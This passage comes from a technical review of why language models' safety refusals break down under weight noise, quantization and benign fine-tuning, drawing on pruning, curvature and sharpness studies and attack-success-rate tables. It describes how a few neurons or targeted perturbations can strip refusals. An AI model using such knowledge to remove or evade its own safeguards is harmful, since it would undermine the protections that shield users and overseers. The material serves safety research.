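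The refusal rate is a poor substitute for that check because it doesn't measure how large the margins are. Two models could both refuse 94% of harmful requests, the first with typical margins of 4 and the second with typical margins of 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 would flip 2.3% of the first-token choices behind the first model's refusals and 31% of those behind the second's. Small margins could therefore explain the collapse of Llama-3.2-1B, which refused 94% of requests before quantization, but this remains a guess without measured margins.

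Margins and symmetric noise can't explain a one-sided change in a model that complies about as often as it refuses. Llama-3.2-3B complied with nearly half of Kaya's jailbreak prompts, so symmetric noise should have produced similar numbers of new refusals and new compliant replies. Real rounding instead produced about four times as many new refusals as new compliant replies.

An offset would produce this pattern. As with the refusal rate, a particular rounding error E changes a margin by a fixed amount, about ∇m · E. If this change is negative for most refusals, the rounding pushes most of them towards compliance. With a standard deviation of 2, a refusal with a margin of 4 flips 6.7% of the time if the offset is −1 and 0.6% of the time if it is +1. An offset could also account for some of the flips that the noise model did not predict. In one chat model that *The Vulnerability Window* tested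 as a judge, rounding overturned decisions three to five standard deviations from a tie, where symmetric noise would change almost none.

Rounding and noise also differ in their effects on ordinary tasks. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Gong and colleagues compared real 4-bit rounding with noise of equal power. A model with 0.6 billion parameters was 3.4 points less accurate with rounding than with noise, while a model with 1.7 billion parameters was 11.9 points more accurate with rounding. With a second draw of noise, the smaller model's accuracy was 33.4% instead of 38.6%, so which does more damage can depend on the draw.

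Nobody yet knows how to predict the offset of a new build. Kaya tried using a direction in the models' internal signals that Arditi and colleagues (2024) had linked to refusal. Rounding moved Qwen2.5-3B's signals away from refusal along this direction, consistent with its increase in harmful replies. But several other altered copies moved nearly as far without becoming more compliant, and across 15 copies the correlation with behaviour was weak and not significant. In Llama-3.2-3B the correlation was barely significant, and the copy whose compliance fell the most had moved away from refusal rather than towards it.

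Margins measured on the original model can therefore help a developer find the refusals most at risk, but not predict whether a given 4-bit copy will refuse more or less overall. They also don't explain why safety training produces wide margins in one model and thin ones in another.

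## Explanation by the size, location and sharpness of safety training

Decision margins come from training, so a fuller explanation has to identify what about safety training leaves refusals vulnerable. Researchers have suggested that it changes the model too slightly and too late in training, that its effects depend on too few weights, and that it ends at a point where small changes to the weights do unusually large damage. All three could be true of the same model, but they predict weakness to different kinds of perturbation.

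### A small change made late

Developers teach refusal near the end of training, with far less data than they use for pretraining. If behaviour learned last and from the least data is lost first, almost any perturbation of the weights should damage refusal before it damages knowledge.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) develops this idea into a theory called elasticity. It treats a language model as a tool for compressing text, because a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. Bach and colleagues give the compression rate for a dataset D as

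γ = H(D) / H_θ(D),

where H(D) is the smallest average number of bits that could encode the data, and H_θ(D) is the number needed with the model's predictions. If the data require at least 2 bits per token and the model needs 2.5, the rate is 80%. According to the theory, a disturbance changes this rate more for small datasets than for large ones, so a model tends to keep what it learned from pretraining and lose what it learned from safety training.

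The experiments that Bach and colleagues describe disturb the weights through further training, so they don't test noise or rounding. The theory also fits the noise results poorly in one respect. Elasticity grows with model size, so larger models should lose their refusals more easily, but Peng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found that larger models tolerate more noise.

The late timing of safety training can't be the whole explanation, because models also get much of their mathematics and coding training after pretraining. In the Llama and Qwen models that Chen and colleagues tested, refusal survived as much noise as general knowledge, which comes mostly from pretraining, and coding failed with less noise.

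Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, more directly compared skills and refusals that were both learned late in training. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, news articles or refusals, then fine-tuned each copy on 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The news training had raised Qwen's score on questions about the articles from 32.1 to 39.4. After the fine-tuning, the score was 37.9, so the model kept about four fifths of the gain. The copy trained on 10,000 refusals had fulfilled none of the harmful requests before the same fine-tuning, and fulfilled 67.5% of them afterward.

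Qwen had learned both behaviours late and kept only one of them. This is the only clear case of the four. In the other three, the models had hardly any new skill to lose, because the science training changed both models' scores by 2 points or less and the news articles raised Llama's score by only 1.6 points.

### Whether more safety training helps

If refusals are weak because they receive little training, more training should strengthen them. Guo and colleagues also varied the number of safety examples. The table gives the ASR after they fine-tuned each model on 100 ordinary instructions from one of two public collections:

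| Model and instructions | No extra safety examples | 256 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

Using 10,000 examples instead of 256 lowered the ASR in every row, by between 5 and 26 points. Yet every model with 256 extra examples, despite having an ASR of 0% before the fine-tuning, ended up less safe than the same model with none. Elasticity theory predicts something like this, because it holds that deeper safety training pulls models further from their pretrained state and so makes them revert faster. But by that reasoning the models with 10,000 examples should have done worst, and they did not.

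These figures are averages over only two random seeds, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The lowest ASR in the table is still about 60%, so forty times as much safety data gave rather little protection against this kind of fine-tuning.

Refusals were also quick to restore after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca instructions, with ten safety examples enough to return the ASR to 0%. This suggests that fine-tuning had changed the models' decisions without erasing what they knew about harmful requests. Quick recovery isn't unique to refusal, though, since Li and colleagues largely restored mathematical ability in rounded models with a few hundred examples.

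A large amount of training doesn't always make an ability robust, either. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) added Gaussian noise of the same size to base models from different stages of pretraining. The more text a model had been trained on, the more the noise raised its perplexity. Beyond a certain point, a model trained for longer was worse after the noise was added than one trained for less time.

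Language models are trained more on text prediction than on anything else, yet in this test text prediction became more sensitive to weight perturbation as training continued. The test did not include refusal, so it can't show which of the two is more fragile. The result does weaken the view that capability is robust and safety is a thin layer on top of it.

### A few weights

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known support for the idea that safety occupies a small part of the model. The researchers searched the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama2-chat for weights that mattered for refusals but little for ordinary tasks, and found that these made up about 3% of the weights. They also divided each weight matrix into simpler components, called ranks, and found that about 2.5% of these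 were critical to safety. Removing the critical parts raised the models' attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while their average accuracy on six tasks changed little.

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, repeated the search with whole neurons and sorted them by the abilities they supported. Only 1.3% of the neurons in Llama2-7B-chat and 1.4% in Llama3-8B-Instruct served safety alone. Removing them raised the ASR by 56 points in the first model and 71 in the second, while task accuracy fell by 1.3 and 3.6 points. Other neurons served both safety and ordinary tasks. Removing the neurons that appeared to serve only ordinary tasks in Llama2 also raised the ASR, by 18 points, and lowered accuracy by 16. Refusal therefore relies partly on neurons specific to safety and partly on the model's general competence.

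Later work found much less separation. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) examined five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They calculated the main directions in which alignment had moved each model's weights, then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful replies and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. These partial updates were unusually effective in both cases, improving mathematics after training on mathematics and increasing harm after training on harmful replies.

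Ponkshe and colleagues also trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. When they removed the part of the update along the alignment directions, harmfulness and mathematical skill declined together. They conclude that training along these directions changes behaviour a great deal in general, and that no linear subspace of the weights is specific to safety.

Both findings can be right, because Wei and colleagues asked which weights a model needs to refuse, while Ponkshe and colleagues asked which directions training uses to change its behaviour. A model could need a few particular weights for refusal even though the training that alters refusal also moves many weights the model uses for mathematics. The separation may also depend on the type of model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that refusal was less cleanly separable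 from general capability in four reasoning models than in ordinary chat models.

### Why concentration matters less for random noise

Even if safety depends on only a few weights, random noise wouldn't necessarily destroy it early. The noise disturbs every weight, so only about 3% of its total power falls on any given 3% of the weights, whereas a targeted change can put all of its power on them.

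For small changes, one can write the damage to refusal as

damage ≈ ½ (λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂² + …),

where xᵢ is how far the weights move in direction i, and λᵢ is the curvature, or how quickly the damage grows in that direction. Noise with standard deviation σ in every direction causes average damage of ½σ² times the sum of all the curvatures. A step of length L in the most sensitive direction causes ½L² times the largest curvature.

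Here are two invented models in which the curvatures add up to the same total:

| | Spread out | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive directions | 1,000, each with curvature 1 | 10, each with curvature 100 |
| Average damage from noise with σ = 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Standard deviation between draws of noise | 22 | 224 |
| Damage from a targeted step of length 1 | 0.5 | 50 |

The concentrated model is a hundred times as vulnerable to a targeted step but no more vulnerable to noise on average. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result that the expected damage from a random step of fixed length depends on the average curvature over all directions.

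Concentration does make the damage vary ten times as much from one draw of noise to the next. This is consistent with Badkur and Dak's finding that refusal varied far more between draws than other abilities did, but they used a noise level at which this formula for small changes probably no longer holds.

The best evidence that safety is concentrated in a few neurons comes from worst-case changes, as this reasoning would suggest. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) looked for the perturbations that most harmed a model's safety training. Fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for over 80% of the resulting rise in the safety loss (the quantity that safety training is meant to reduce), while random groups of the same size accounted for much less.

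Fine-tuning falls between random noise and a deliberate attack. Its first steps may avoid the directions that safety is sensitive to, but Springer and colleagues show that the curvature of the new task's loss can steer later steps towards them. Under their conditions, the distance moved in the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time. Damage grows with the square of that distance, so it grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. At that rate, doubling the length of a short training run would multiply the damage by about sixteen.

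Springer and colleagues confirmed that safety curvature is concentrated in a few directions, but they did not measure the bending because it would have taken too much computation. Their proof also applies to any other skill defined by a set of preferred replies, including mathematics. It can therefore explain how harmless fine-tuning damages refusal, but not why it would damage refusal more than other skills.

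### Probes inside quantized models

Rounding error has a pattern, so it could be larger in the parts of a model that matter for safety. Kadadekar tested this in the AWQ and GPTQ builds by selecting the 5% of neurons in each tested layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These safety-associated neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

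The imbalance appeared across the builds in general and was no greater in those that lost their refusals, which doesn't support this explanation. However, Kadadekar had only eleven quantized builds for this test, seven of which had lost their refusals, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

Kadadekar also measured the direction in the models' internal signals that separates refusing from complying. Its cosine similarity to the original direction stayed above 0.97 (a turn of less than about 14 degrees) in every quantized build, including those that lost most of their refusals. Kaya cites Chhabra and Khalili (2025), who found similarities above 0.99 after 8-bit and AWQ quantization. Rounding evidently barely changes the direction, so something else must cause the loss of refusals.

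Rounding may push the model's signals along the direction without changing the direction itself. However, such movement predicted behaviour poorly across Kaya's altered copies, and no better within a single copy. When the reply already had a compliant opening, 4-bit rounding moved Qwen2.5-3B's signals 0.80 units away from refusal, and the model did more harm. When Qwen began its own replies to jailbreak prompts, the same rounding moved the signals further, by 1.42 units, but compliance did not change significantly. Neither Kadadekar nor Kaya measured how far a model's signals had to move before its reply changed. That distance could differ between prompts and between models, as decision margins do.

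Kadadekar had more success with a score based on how much the openings and lengths of refusals had changed. It flagged all ten dangerous or nearly dangerous builds, along with 12 of the other 35. Kadadekar tuned the score on these same builds, so it may do worse on new ones. It also requires running harmful prompts through the quantized model, and a developer who does that could count the refusals instead.

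### Sharp and flat regions

Liu and colleagues favour the remaining explanation, that safety training ends at a sharp point in the loss landscape. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, define sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. This is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. From a minimum with sharpness λ, moving the weights a distance α in that direction raises the loss by about ½λα². If the loss may rise by at most r, the weights can move about √(2r/λ) in that direction, so quadrupling the sharpness halves the distance.

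Sharpness measures the curvature of the loss in the worst direction, but the average damage from noise depends on the sum of the curvatures in all directions. A refusal loss could therefore be sharper than a mathematics loss and still rise less on average under noise. Chen and colleagues also found that a tiny step in the worst direction ruined every ability, which suggests that sharp directions are not unique to safety.

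Guo and colleagues come closest to measuring both kinds of curvature in one model. They used the Fisher matrix, which estimates curvature from how strongly the weights affect the probability of the desired reply. The desired replies were 100 refusals for safety and, for comparison, 100 correct answers to science questions. Before any extra training, the strongest directions accounted for 49.1% of the measured safety curvature and 27.1% of the science curvature.

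These percentages show that safety curvature was more concentrated, but not that it was greater, because Guo and colleagues divided each set of curvatures by its own total before comparing them. This explanation depends on how the absolute curvature of a refusal loss compares with that of a task loss when both are measured in the same way on the same aligned checkpoint. No published study seems to report both values.

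Guo and colleagues' absolute measurements go against the idea of a sharp spot, because training on 10,000 refusals reduced the largest safety curvature about a hundredfold in most layers. However, they measured curvature on 100 refusals from the training data, and the Fisher estimate shrinks automatically as a model grows more confident in the replies it is tested on. For a single token, the relevant gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right token. If p rises from 50% to 95%, the gradient falls tenfold and its square, which the Fisher estimate uses, falls a hundredfold. Much of the drop in curvature could therefore simply mean that the model had learned its training examples.

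After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions, the safety curvature in one part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold, while the science curvature in a copy trained on science rose only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues think this sharpening is part of why refusals fail. But the same problem arises here, because the fine-tuned model had already become less likely to refuse, which would by itself raise the curvature estimate. The sharpening may therefore be a result of the weakened refusals rather than a cause.

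In the same study, copying the aligned model's final-layer signals into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. Because the final signals determine the next word, copying them would restore the preference wherever in the network the damage had occurred, so this result doesn't show that the damage is in the last layer.

Another way to test the explanation is to fine-tune with a method that seeks flat regions. After 100 Alpaca instructions, the Qwen copy with 256 safety examples had an ASR of 18.7% with this method, compared with 72.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. The improvement in Llama was much smaller, from 85.7% to 77.6%. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts how the weights can change but does not look for flat regions, did better in both models, with ASRs of 0.1% in Qwen and 24.5% in Llama. Both methods also preserved more general knowledge than ordinary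 fine-tuning. Limiting how the weights move seems to protect a model's abilities in general, and flatness may be only a small part of the reason.

Measuring sharpness directly in large models takes a lot of computation because the standard method can need hundreds of second-derivative calculations. Kalra and colleagues use a substitute, the size of the smallest step in the direction of training that makes the loss rise. Finding it takes five or six evaluations of the loss, and the method works in models with 7 billion parameters. They also used it to measure the curvature of one loss while training on another. Nobody seems to have applied it to refusal, but it would be a practical way to compare refusal and mathematics along the same direction in weight space.

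### Extra safety training and training under noise

If safety training ends at a sharp spot, more training of the same kind shouldn't make refusals much more resistant to noise, but training that takes noise into account should. Liu and colleagues tried both on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They first gave the model 100 more steps of ordinary safety training. Then they refined it with a method that tests a random change to the weights and its opposite, and moves the weights towards whichever gives the lower safety loss. They applied this refinement only to the layers where noise and rounding had damaged safety most.

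The aim of the refinement is to reduce the gap

average over v of f(θ + ρv) − f(θ),

where f is the safety loss, v is random noise and ρ sets its size. For small noise, this gap is ½ρ² times the sum of the curvatures, so the method targets the quantity that matters for random noise instead of the single sharpest direction.

With noise at σ = 2, the ASR by the HarmBench classifier was 16.7% in the original model, 12.0% after the 100 extra steps and 10.7% after the refinement. The extra steps had also lowered the ASR without noise, from 10.7% to 6.7%. A fairer measure of robustness is therefore how much each disturbance raises the ASR of the model it is applied to. The table gives these rises in percentage points:

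| Disturbance and measure | Original | After 100 extra steps | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, HarmBench classifier | 6.0 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Noise, Llama Guard 3 | 14.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Noise, refusal phrases | 15.0 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| 4-bit weights, HarmBench classifier | 10.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 4-bit weights, Llama Guard 3 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 4-bit weights, refusal phrases | 9.5 | 6.3 | 2.3 |

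The first row matches the prediction of the sharp-spot explanation, because extra training barely changed the rise caused by noise and the refinement reduced it further. But in the other five rows, ordinary safety training cut the rise by about a third to three quarters, and in most of those rows the refinement added little.

The refinement's benefit under noise is also uncertain. The drop from 12.0% to 10.7% is about four replies in 300, which could easily be chance. When Liu and colleagues refined all the layers instead of the selected ones, the ASR under noise did not change on any of the three measures. That version did lower the ASR with 4-bit weights, from 9.0% to 6.7% by the HarmBench classifier. If training under random noise worked by flattening the region around the model, it would be strange for it to help against rounding but not against noise.

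Extra safety training does not protect against every disturbance. Shahani and colleagues found that deeper safety training gave no additional protection against activation noise. Liu and colleagues' results partly agree. At one level of activation noise, the rate of harmful responses, as judged by the HarmBench classifier, rose by 15.0 points in the model without the extra safety training steps and by 14.4 points in the model with them.

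For changes to the weights, though, the 100 steps, which took about 19 minutes, removed most of the gap between safety and capability in this model. The original Llama-3-8B was the best example of a model whose refusals fail before its task skill when its weights are rounded. With 4-bit weights, the retrained model lost 3.8 points of task accuracy, and its ASR rose by less than 3.8 points on two of the three measures. With noise at σ = 2, it lost 6.3 points of accuracy, and its ASR rose by between 5.0 and 7.3 points.

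A model with too little safety training could behave this way, with refusals that work normally but have thin margins. More training would then widen the margins without having to find a flatter region. Liu and colleagues did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the retrained model may resist rounding partly because it refuses more requests of all kinds.
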